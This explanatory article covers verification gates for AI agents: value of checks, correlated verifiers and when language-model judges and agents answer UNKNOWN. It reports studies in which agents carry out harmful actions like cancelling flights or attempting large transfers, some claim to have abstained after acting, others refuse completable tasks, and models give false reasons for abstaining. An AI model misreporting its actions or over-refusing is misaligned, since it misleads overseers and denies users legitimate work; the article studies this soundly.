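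Adaptive allocation helps avoid using too much compute on easy tasks and too little on hard ones. But it relies on an estimate of task difficulty, which can be badly wrong when the agent is confident but mistaken. A fixed reserve does not depend on that estimate, and it keeps compute available for the required checks even if the agent keeps editing. If the pipeline makes those checks compulsory, they also run when the controller judges them unnecessary.

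Suppose the controller gives each patch in a group a 95% chance of being good, but only 70% of them are. If it skips the tests and releases them all, 30% of the released patches are bad. If the shop tests every patch, and 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones pass (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%, of the patches that pass are good. This requires a test run for every patch, including those that were never in doubt.

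The shop can use both methods by keeping its reserve of 20,000 tokens and letting a controller divide the other 80,000 among editing, new attempts and additional checks. The controller may add checks but not cancel the required ones. Patel's comparison did not include a fixed reserve, so it doesn't show how much better or worse this arrangement would do than a fully adaptive one.

### Do these results apply to agents that can abstain?

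Most of these experiments measured the share of problems with a correct final answer, a score that withholding an answer can't raise. Suppose one system answers all 100 problems and gets 69 right, while another gets 60 right and 5 wrong and returns UNKNOWN on 35. The first system scores higher. At the shop's costs, though, its 31 errors would come to 310 units, while the second system's 5 errors and 35 referrals to the programmer would come to 67.5.

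Choosing the best of several candidates is also easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. Every method in Montgomery and colleagues' comparison returns one of the 32 solutions, even when all of them are wrong. Their training data left out problems on which all ten sample solutions were wrong, because such problems have no correct solution to rank above the others. An agent should abstain on these problems. A team that wants to use such a verifier as a gate would need to include them when it sets the threshold, and check how often the verifier passes its top-ranked solution when every candidate is wrong.

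The limit that false accepts place on accepted work follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any gate. The recommended mixes of solutions and reviews don't transfer as well. Extra solutions make it more likely that at least one is correct, which helps on a benchmark, but they don't make a PASS more reliable. If false accepts would do serious harm, an agent should probably use more of its compute for checking than Singhi and colleagues recommend, though none of these studies measured how much more.

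Voting may not be possible for patches, because two correct patches can be completely different code, whereas correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same number. The shop could compare how the patches behave on the same orders, but running them is already much of the work of testing.

The compute needed for checking, relative to producing the work, also differs. Singhi and colleagues' reviews took as much compute as a solution or twice as much. In the shop, a patch takes 70,000 tokens and a test run takes 8,000, so λ, the ratio of checking to producing, is about 0.11. Skipping the tests on nine patches would save 72,000 tokens, barely enough to write a tenth patch.

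## When is another check worth paying for?

After an UNKNOWN verdict, an agent can abstain, check again or escalate. Another check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does next and its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses.

Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which ships parcels to addresses it remembers from earlier orders. One address is sixty days old, and nothing in the agent's memory shows whether the customer has moved. If the parcel contains leaflets, sending it to the wrong address would cost less than confirming the address. If it contains a camera, the agent should confirm the address first, and hold the parcel if it can't. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of shipments to show that an agent can't decide whether to check from the evidence alone, since the evidence is the same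 for both parcels.

### What one check is worth

Their derivation uses five quantities:

- p, the chance that the address is wrong
- r, the verifier's reliability, meaning the chance that it confirms a right address and also the chance that it refutes a wrong one
- θ, the harm from shipping to a wrong address
- κ, the cost of abstaining, which here means holding the parcel
- c, the cost of the check

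(In the earlier example of Chow's rule, p was the chance that a candidate is good. Here it is the chance of an error.)

Without a check, shipping costs θp on average and holding costs κ, so the agent takes the cheaper option. A check confirms the address with probability

π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r).

After a confirmation, the chance that the address is wrong falls to p⁺ = p(1 − r)/π. After a refutation, it rises to p⁻ = pr/(1 − π). The agent again takes the cheaper option in each case, so the expected cost of checking first is

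c + π × min(θp⁺, κ) + (1 − π) × min(θp⁻, κ).

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to ship a parcel to an address that has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2). Shipping to a wrong address costs θ = 10, holding the parcel costs κ = 1, and a check that is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) costs c = 0.1. Without the check, shipping has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so holding is better at a cost of 1. The check confirms the address 74% of the time. The chance of error is then 2.7%, so the agent ships at an expected cost of 0.27. The other 26% of the time, the chance of error is 69%, so the agent holds the parcel at a cost of 1. Checking first therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.56, which is 0.44 less than holding at once.

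If only the harm changes, the best choice changes too:

| Harm θ | Ship at once | Hold at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | ship |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.44 | check |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | check |
| 34 | 6.80 | 1.00 | 1.04 | hold |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | hold |

The check is worth its cost for harms between 2 and 32. Between 32 and 37, it could still change the decision, but it costs more than it saves. Above 37, even a confirmed address leaves an expected loss of more than 1, so the agent would hold the parcel whatever the check finds. A rule of "always check when the stakes are high" would therefore waste money on the most dangerous parcels. The upper limit exists because the verifier makes errors. A perfect verifier is worth using at any high harm if it costs less than (1 − p)κ, which is 0.8 here.

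The whole benefit of a check comes from the parcels that the agent holds after a refutation. If the agent ships regardless of the result, the expected loss is still 0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 6.92 = 2, so the check doesn't lower the average risk of the planned action.

The check itself may end in UNKNOWN. If half of the look-ups fail for reasons unrelated to the address, the saving, before subtracting the fee, falls from 0.54 to 0.27, which is still more than the fee of 0.1.

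The ceiling of 37 also assumes that the agent gets only one answer. At a harm of 50, one confirmation isn't enough, but two from verifiers with independent errors reduce the chance of a wrong address to 0.3%. Checking once, and then again only after a confirmation, has a total expected loss of 0.62, compared with 1 for holding immediately. An agent that looks only one check ahead would miss this option, because the first check has no value without the second.

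### Does the rule work in practice?

Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard that applies this reasoning to several stored facts at once. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an assistant sends messages and changes phone settings. AMV-Guard's average verification cost was 33.9% lower than that of a version that chose its checks in advance. Neither version approved a harmful action, and both executed every safe one. On the development data, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions executed from 17% to 100%.

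In another test, the team varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and evidence fixed. AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. At high loss, it let no harmful action through, while a version that ignored the loss let through 64.2%. But at medium loss, AMV-Guard also let through 64.2%. The rule minimises expected cost, so it can allow frequent harm if the stated loss is small. Underestimating θ would have the same effect.

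The results were weaker in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, to which the team transferred only the core of the gate. Verification cost fell by 21.3%, but 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action that the gate had approved. Task success was 28%, compared with 30.5% for the version with fixed checks.

### How passes add up

A gate often has no trustworthy value for p, but there may still be a known rate at which a check passes bad work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how to combine passes using only that rate. In its protocol, a language model defends a claim and a person checks one detail of it per round. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it when the evidence reaches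 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

If q is 0.2 and the target δ is 1%, the evidence has to reach 100. Each pass multiplies it by 5, taking it from 1 to 5, then 25, then 125, so three passes are enough. The chance that a false claim gets three passes is at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The checks don't have to be independent, but the 20% limit has to hold in every round given everything that happened before, including earlier passes, and no matter how the model defends the claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim then stays below δ, even if the person decides when to stop as results come in. The guarantee covers one fixed claim, so if the agent revises its work, a new review begins, and the risk accumulates over retries as it does for any gate.

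Weak checks have to be repeated many times. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for clashes by drawing one requirement at random in each round. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, each draw has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and the organiser needs 459 draws to bring the chance of missing it every time below 1%. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and, if the organiser makes no mistakes, would show for certain whether any requirement is broken.

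Errors by the person checking also raise the number of passes needed. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability h, the limit becomes 1 − h(1 − q). With h = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the limit is 0.28, and four passes are needed instead of three. Each extra round also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after four rounds is only 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

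Running out of rounds also counts as a rejection in this protocol, so the verdict alone doesn't distinguish UNKNOWN from FAIL.

### Asking the same verifier again

Suppose the shop's test suite passes 20% of bad patches because it has no test for vouchers. The same patches pass on every run, so after three runs the gate still accepts 20% of bad patches, rather than the less than 1% implied by the evidence value of 125. A bad patch that passes once has a 100% chance of passing again, so the condition has failed.

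A model acting as judge gives less predictable answers, but repeating it can cause much the same problem. Suppose 10% of bad patches fool the judge every time, and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of passing on each call. A single call passes 20% of bad patches. A bad patch that has passed once passes again 56% of the time, and one that has passed twice passes a third time 91% of the time. Requiring three passes therefore lets through about 10% of bad patches, instead of the 0.8% expected if every bad patch had a 20% chance of passing on each call. More calls to this judge can't reduce the share that gets through below 10%.

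Repeating a check is safe when each run brings new evidence. The organiser's random draws do this because every round has the same chance of exposing a flawed schedule. Using different verifiers may also work, but two models from different companies can share training data and make the same mistakes, so a team has to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, propose a way to measure it. Their controller, VStress-CA, estimates how much a new verdict would reveal about whether the candidate is good, beyond what the existing verdicts already reveal. In symbols, this is the conditional mutual information

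D = I(Y; V | S),

where Y is the truth, V is the new verdict and S is the set of verdicts already received. A verifier that always repeats an earlier verdict has D = 0, however accurate it is. The controller estimates D from labelled cases, subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the estimate and divides by the cost of the call. It then calls the verifier with the highest result.

After each verdict, the controller estimates the probability that the candidate is good. If the probability of either good or bad reaches a set threshold, it issues that decision. Otherwise, it calls another verifier if one of those remaining offers enough information for its cost and the call budget allows it. If not, it abstains instead of guessing. Failed calls also count against the budget.

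This stopping rule doesn't account for the harm of a mistake. A verdict can be informative but unable to change the decision, as with the address check when the harm is 50, so a gate that uses D should also apply Wang and colleagues' test.

In a simulation, Hu and colleagues gave each of five verdicts a 35% chance of being wrong and let a majority decide. When the errors were independent, the majority was 11 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict, close to what simple arithmetic predicts. When the other verdicts copied the first about half the time, the gain was 6 points, and when they always copied it, there was no gain. When each verdict had a 65% chance of being wrong, voting lowered accuracy by 12 points.

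They report a similar pattern for real verifiers. Balanced accuracy in the table below is the average of accuracy on good candidates and accuracy on bad ones, calculated before any abstention.

| Verifiers | Calls | Balanced accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one verifier, once | 1 | 71.9% | 98.2% | 72.5% |
| one verifier, five times | 5 | 72.2% | 90.5% | 74.9% |
| verifiers with little overlap | 5 | 80.2% | 58.7% | 91.9% |

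Repeating the same verifier added almost nothing. With roughly the same total number of calls, VStress-CA reached 65.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 60.5% for checking each candidate once and 63.8% for checking each five times.

These results are weak evidence, though. Much of the work is synthetic, and the appendix still contains instructions for writing up the results. The measures of dependence also conflict. For verifiers from different model families, the paper reports a disagreement rate of 43% and a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.74. Kappa can't exceed the share of cases on which two verifiers agree, which would be 57%, so the two figures can't describe the same verdicts. The arithmetic is a stronger argument against repeating a verifier than these results are.

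### A cheap check first, a strong check when in doubt

A pipeline can save its most reliable verifier for cases that a cheaper one can't settle. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study this arrangement with a weak verifier that gives a score between 0 and 1 and a strong verifier whose verdict they treat as the truth. If the score is a calibrated probability, the best policy is Chow's rule with the strong check in place of abstention. The policy accepts scores above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

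A calibrated verifier can still be useless, for example if 70% of patches are good and it gives every patch a score of 0.7. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1. The gate escalates fewer cases when the scores are sharper.

Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, doesn't need calibrated scores. It adjusts both thresholds as cases arrive, based on the strong verifier's results. It also sends the strong verifier a random sample of the cases it would normally accept or reject on the weak score alone, because mistakes in those cases would otherwise go undetected.

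Suppose the target is to accept at most 5% of bad answers on the weak score alone, the step size is 0.01, and the gate audits one in ten of the answers above the upper threshold. When an audit finds a bad answer there, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.1, or 0.095. Dividing by 0.1 makes each audited answer count as ten. When the strong verifier finds a bad answer in the middle region, where the gate escalates everything, the threshold falls by 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The lower threshold moves in the corresponding way to limit the share of good answers rejected.

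The guarantee covers both kinds of error and makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak verifier. With 95% probability, the share of bad answers accepted without a strong check is at most the target plus

(1 + 2η/a)/(ηN) + √(8.76/(Na)) + 1.46/(Na),

where η is the step size, a is the lowest audit rate and N is the number of bad answers so far. The same formula limits false rejects, with N as the number of good answers. The allowance shrinks slowly. With η = 0.05, a = 0.1 and 1,000 bad answers, it is about 35 percentage points, so a target of 5% guarantees only 40%. With 100,000 bad answers it is about 3 points. The shop, with 100 bug reports a year, would get no useful guarantee, although the actual error rates could still be close to the targets.

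In the experiments they were. With both targets at 15%, the running error rates settled near 15% on mathematics problems and on small Sudoku puzzles. The Sudoku results show how much strong checking the method saves when the weak verifier scores each proposed digit:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| strong verifier on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| selective, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
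| selective, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| selective, 20% targets | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the selective policy used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less sharp, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be much more common on one type of task than on another, because both guarantees are averages over all cases.

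### When the strong verifier is a person

A person is usually the most expensive verifier and the hardest to scale. Suppose a clerk can phone the customer about an address, at a cost of 0.35 and with a reliability of 0.98. The look-up still costs 0.1 and has a reliability of 0.9, but a second look-up would only repeat the first one's mistakes. If the clerk's errors are independent of the look-up's, the expected costs are:

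| Harm | Hold at once | Look-up only | Clerk only | Look-up, then clerk if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

When the harm is 10, the look-up is enough. When it is 30 or 100, the best policy is to send the clerk only the parcels that the look-up has confirmed. The agent holds the others without consulting the clerk, who then handles about a quarter fewer parcels.

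If more parcels are waiting than the clerk can handle, the shop should make the calls that save the most. For a confirmed parcel with a harm of 37, shipping and holding both cost 1, and a call saves 0.58. With a harm of 1,000, a call saves only 0.06, because holding the parcel still costs just 1 and shipping it carries a considerable risk even with the clerk's approval. The clerk should start with the parcels for which shipping and holding are closest in cost, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones.

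Selective Strong Verification holds error rates near their targets but does not limit the number of strong checks, so a run of doubtful cases could overwhelm a single reviewer. A team with fixed capacity would have to leave some of those cases as UNKNOWN or accept more errors.

There is little evidence on how long human reviewers take or how accurate they are. Hu and colleagues report an audit with 128 items in each of four groups. Review took 2.18 minutes per item when the verifiers had clearly agreed and 3.07 minutes when the controller had abstained. What the paper calls "human–oracle agreement" was 95% for the clear items and 81% for the withheld ones, so reviewers were apparently less reliable on the latter. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper doesn't give the number of reviewers and its description allows a separately built program to replace the person.

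Smaller checks may help a tired or hurried reviewer. Zhang and colleagues model a person's reliability as rising with effort and expertise and falling with how much they have to keep in mind. In their example, a person checks the product of two matrices either by redoing the whole multiplication or by running five short randomised tests that take the same total effort. The five tests limit false accepts to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, but they lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product from 94% to 91%. The reliability figures are assumptions rather than measurements. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the example's 5% target for false accepts.

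Giving the reviewer the agent's own explanation is riskier. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, and then their PASS adds much less evidence than a separate check would.

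## Do language models say UNKNOWN when they should?

The case for a third verdict depends on the verifier returning UNKNOWN in the right cases. This is fairly easy for a test suite, because the pipeline can observe what causes an UNKNOWN, such as a crashed server or a missing test. A language model acting as judge has to recognise for itself that its evidence is inconclusive, and an agent has to recognise that it shouldn't carry out a task. In experiments, models often decide without enough evidence and sometimes withhold answers they could have given.

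### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and score models. OpenAI's post about the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true.

Kalai and colleagues argue that when a language model first learns to predict text, it will produce some false statements if it can't distinguish them from facts, for the same statistical reasons that a classifier makes errors. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that always guesses.

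Training on human preferences may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and a model that learns from their ratings can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, rather than adding more hallucination tests beside them. A talk on the paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the new rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers. If that target confidence is t, the penalty has to be t / (1 − t), because the expected score

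p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

is then positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, exceeds t. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 9. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. One that is 95% sure would expect 0.5 points, so it should answer.

This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. The online shop's gate releases a patch at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points. The software verification competition SV-COMP already scores its entrants this way.

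The penalty removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't calibrate the model's confidence. The model also needs the target, which can differ between tasks.

### Judges that may answer UNKNOWN

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) measured how much a third verdict helps a judge. They took 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each option separately, 3,996 in all. In one condition the judge had to answer TRUE or FALSE, and in the other it could also answer UNKNOWN. The judge relied either on its own knowledge or on a written chain of reasoning from the dataset, based on a validated medical knowledge graph (a database of relations between medical concepts). When the judge had the written reasoning, the prompt told it not to use outside knowledge.

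| Evidence | Judge | Forced accuracy | Correct, of all options, with UNKNOWN allowed | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| own knowledge | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| written reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

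Better evidence helped much more than allowing UNKNOWN, which raised accuracy among the decided options by less than one percentage point in every row. Working from its own knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 answered UNKNOWN for only about 12 options and gave wrong verdicts on more than 600 others.

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that structured evidence makes the model abstain selectively, in cases where it is unsure. Their totals only partly support this. With the written reasoning, GPT-5.5 said UNKNOWN on 3.2% of options, and its share of correct verdicts fell by 2.7 points compared with the forced run. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on about 84% of the options it withheld. That is below its usual accuracy, so the withheld options were harder than average, but it withheld about 128 verdicts to avoid about 20 errors. When it worked from its own knowledge, it abstained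 less often but on better-chosen cases, since it would have been right on only about 52% of them.

These estimates are rough, because changing the prompt can alter the other verdicts too. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1 points higher when the prompt allowed UNKNOWN, even though it almost never gave that answer. That shift is larger than any gain in selective accuracy in the table.

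GPT-5.5's stated confidence contained some information about its errors that its labels did not. When the model worked from its own knowledge, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. A pipeline could therefore withhold verdicts below a confidence threshold, set for example with a conformal method, instead of relying on the model to answer UNKNOWN.

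An UNKNOWN can also be a useful signal to look something up. Ranjan and colleagues had the model write its own reasoning and then judge each option against it. If any option came out UNKNOWN, the pipeline fetched definitions from SNOMED CT, a standard collection of clinical terms, and the model judged all the options for that question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, a net gain of about 168 correctly judged options.

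Only 64 of those had been UNKNOWN, so most of the gain came from other options in the same questions. The definitions may not explain the whole gain, because when the team repeated the judgement, they also told the model that exactly one option was true and that it should compare them. When they repeated the judgement without definitions on 100 questions, only one verdict improved. That suggests the definitions mattered, but 100 questions would contain only about ten UNKNOWNs.

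### Taking sides when the evidence conflicts

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, examined claims whose correct verdict in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, is neither "supported" nor "refuted". AVeriTeC labels these claims "conflicting" when some evidence supports them and some refutes them, and "not enough evidence" when the evidence is insufficient to decide. A gate would treat both verdicts as UNKNOWN, with a different reason for each.

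On the 150 claims labelled "conflicting", a panel of three judges chose a side for 28 (18.7%). Four current models judging alone did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. The prompt described the conflicting verdict in detail, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples of the label, so results would probably be worse with a less careful prompt. The judges also took a side at a comparable rate when the correct verdict was "not enough evidence".

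One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. A confidence threshold wouldn't have caught this error, and neither would a search for more evidence, because the evidence already included the qualification.

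The judges could often recognise the conflict. Xu asked two of them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. They said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side, but for fewer than 12% of those on which taking a side was correct. A pipeline could ask about the evidence before asking for a verdict. Xu tried a related method, in which the judge breaks the claim into parts, but many errors remained, and some of the improvement came from the judge labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

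These rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may be less reliable for conflicting claims than for others. The AVeriTeC paper reports substantial agreement between annotators overall but gives no figure for each verdict, and Xu began an independent check but did not finish it. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether the mask claim is conflicting or false.

A fail-closed gate releases work it should have withheld if the judge wrongly returns "supported". A wrong "refuted" still blocks the work, but it hides the fact that the evidence was mixed. Xu notes that Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing predicts this underuse of both non-committal verdicts, but the experiment doesn't test whether training incentives caused it.

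A judge can also defer often and still decide the remaining cases badly. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B review a simulated retail agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. The judge could accept a plan, reject it or answer DEFER. They measured discrimination as the share of bad plans the judge rejected minus the share of good plans it rejected, counting only the plans it decided. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that can't tell good plans from bad scores 0.

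The score was 0.623 for plans of two actions and 0.177 for plans of eight. If the pipeline blocked every deferred plan, 61% of the good eight-action plans would stall. Nearly all the deferrals cited a result that the judge needed to see, which is reasonable when the plan's earlier actions haven't run yet. But the judge also rejected 9 of the 12 good eight-action plans that it didn't defer. The retail test had only 31 good plans at each length, and Han and colleagues found no significant drop in discrimination in AppWorld, their other test environment.

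### Can offering UNKNOWN make a model abstain too much?

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, looked for the opposite mistake, which is answering "Unknown" when the facts settle the answer. They used 1,000 logic problems from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem in the sample gives some facts and a conclusion that those facts make either true or false. Three commercial models first chose between "true" and "false", and then had "Unknown" as a third option. The paper dates from July 2025, but a later revision tests newer models.

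The last column follows from the two before it.

| Model | Problems | Forced accuracy | Correct, of all problems, with UNKNOWN allowed | UNKNOWN | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
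| | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

When the models gave an answer, their accuracy rose from about 79% to about 91%. The share of correct answers fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, which Ling and colleagues present as a serious loss of accuracy. But their measure counts every UNKNOWN as wrong, a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues object to.

The withheld problems were also harder for the models. When the team removed the third option and asked again, about 66% of the answers to these problems were right. Guessing gets half of them right, so models that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score about this well. For a user who wants answers only at 90% confidence, withholding these answers was the right choice on average.

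Some of the models' other behavior in the same experiments is harder to justify. When the team replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the share of problems on which the models chose the extra option changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would choose Cerulean "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The label therefore matters little, and models can choose an extra option whatever it is called.

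The models also gave unreliable reasons for abstaining. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6 to 100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. A team that trusted this reason would look for missing evidence when it needed a stronger judge.

Ling and colleagues suggest that this confusion comes from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Training examples look the same whether the model abstains because a question has no answer or because it is too hard. Instruction tuning made the smaller Gemma models abstain much more often, but this difference mostly disappeared in the larger ones. The strongest models may therefore have less of this problem.

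The type of question mattered even more than the wording of the option. The models seldom chose "Unknown" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4-nano withheld 69.4% of its answers on FLD, where its accuracy when forced to answer was 61.9%. On LogiQA it withheld only 5.6%, although its forced accuracy was lower, at 50.6%, which means it answered far too often. Relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C had little effect, so the layout doesn't explain the difference.

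One possible explanation is that a third option changes what a model can infer when it finds no proof of the conclusion. If only True and False are available, it can infer that the conclusion is probably false, but if Unknown is also available, the facts may not settle the question. Both collections contain problems of that kind, although Ling and colleagues left them out of this part of the test. When they tested those problems separately, the models chose "Unknown" much more often than on the answerable ones, so the verdict was some evidence that a problem couldn't be answered.

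Asking again usually doesn't correct an unnecessary abstention. When the models tried each withheld problem three more times, they abstained every time on 66.1% of the problems. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be 8.2%. Three UNKNOWNs from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than three from independent verifiers, as is also true of repeated PASS verdicts.

### Agents that should stop

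An agent can do harm before it reports a verdict, for instance by cancelling a flight before finding out that it can't book another. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop in time, using 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should do one of the tasks, but the change makes it wrong to go ahead with the other, for example because two records disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

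A program checks the log for actions the agent should or shouldn't have taken, and a model judges the agent's final reply. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

| Model | Correct on tasks to do | Correct on tasks to decline | Correct on both |
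|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same score but opposite weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the tasks it should have declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed on almost a quarter of the tasks it should have completed. Opus may have failed on some of these because it couldn't do them, rather than because it was too cautious. It was the only model that did better at declining tasks than at completing them.

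Being good at a task didn't help a model recognise when to decline it. If the two abilities are independent, a model's score for pairs should be about the product of its other two scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that product is 0.905 × 0.654, or 59%, which is almost exactly its actual score for pairs.

The agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct. They did worst when they found conflicting evidence, getting 28% correct, and Xu found the same weakness in judges. In some tasks, the problem became visible only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after receiving the warning sign in a tool's output.

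Chow's reasoning implies that an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. The agents showed little sign of this. Among the task versions they should have declined, they refused 63.0% of those that involved changing something and 62.0% of those that asked only for information.

Across all these versions, the runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
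|---|---|---|
| held back | refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| held back | did not say that it had abstained | 17.8% |
| went ahead | did not say that anything was wrong | 19.7% |
| went ahead | claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

(For tasks that asked only for information, there was no action to hold back, so the reply alone determined the result.)

The last group is small but dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A pipeline should therefore check the log of actions, not the agent's reply, to confirm that the agent abstained. Silent stops do less damage if the pipeline records a missing verdict as UNKNOWN,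 as a safe gate does for a missing check.

Newer models aren't always better at declining tasks. The Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 percentage points between generations, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at doing tasks but worse at declining them. This suggests that developers can improve how well models decline tasks, but that it doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models generated the tasks, although three human annotators rated 94 to 98% of a sample as well designed.

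### What to measure before relying on UNKNOWN

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, gives advice on testing agents. According to a third-party summary, BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic’s Agent Evaluation Methodology*, the advice includes telling a judge model to return UNKNOWN when it is uncertain, to reduce hallucinations. The summary also recommends having the judge assess one quality at a time and having people periodically calibrate it. Offering UNKNOWN is easy and sensible, but the same option led to almost no abstentions on some tasks and far too many on others, so a team has to test it on its own work.

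The shop could run such a test on old patches whose quality it knows. Suppose it collects 200 cases in which the test results settle whether the patch works, then copies each case, leaving out the decisive result. The judge should return PASS or FAIL on the complete cases and UNKNOWN on the copies. Suppose it returns UNKNOWN on 20 complete cases (10%) and on 120 copies (60%).

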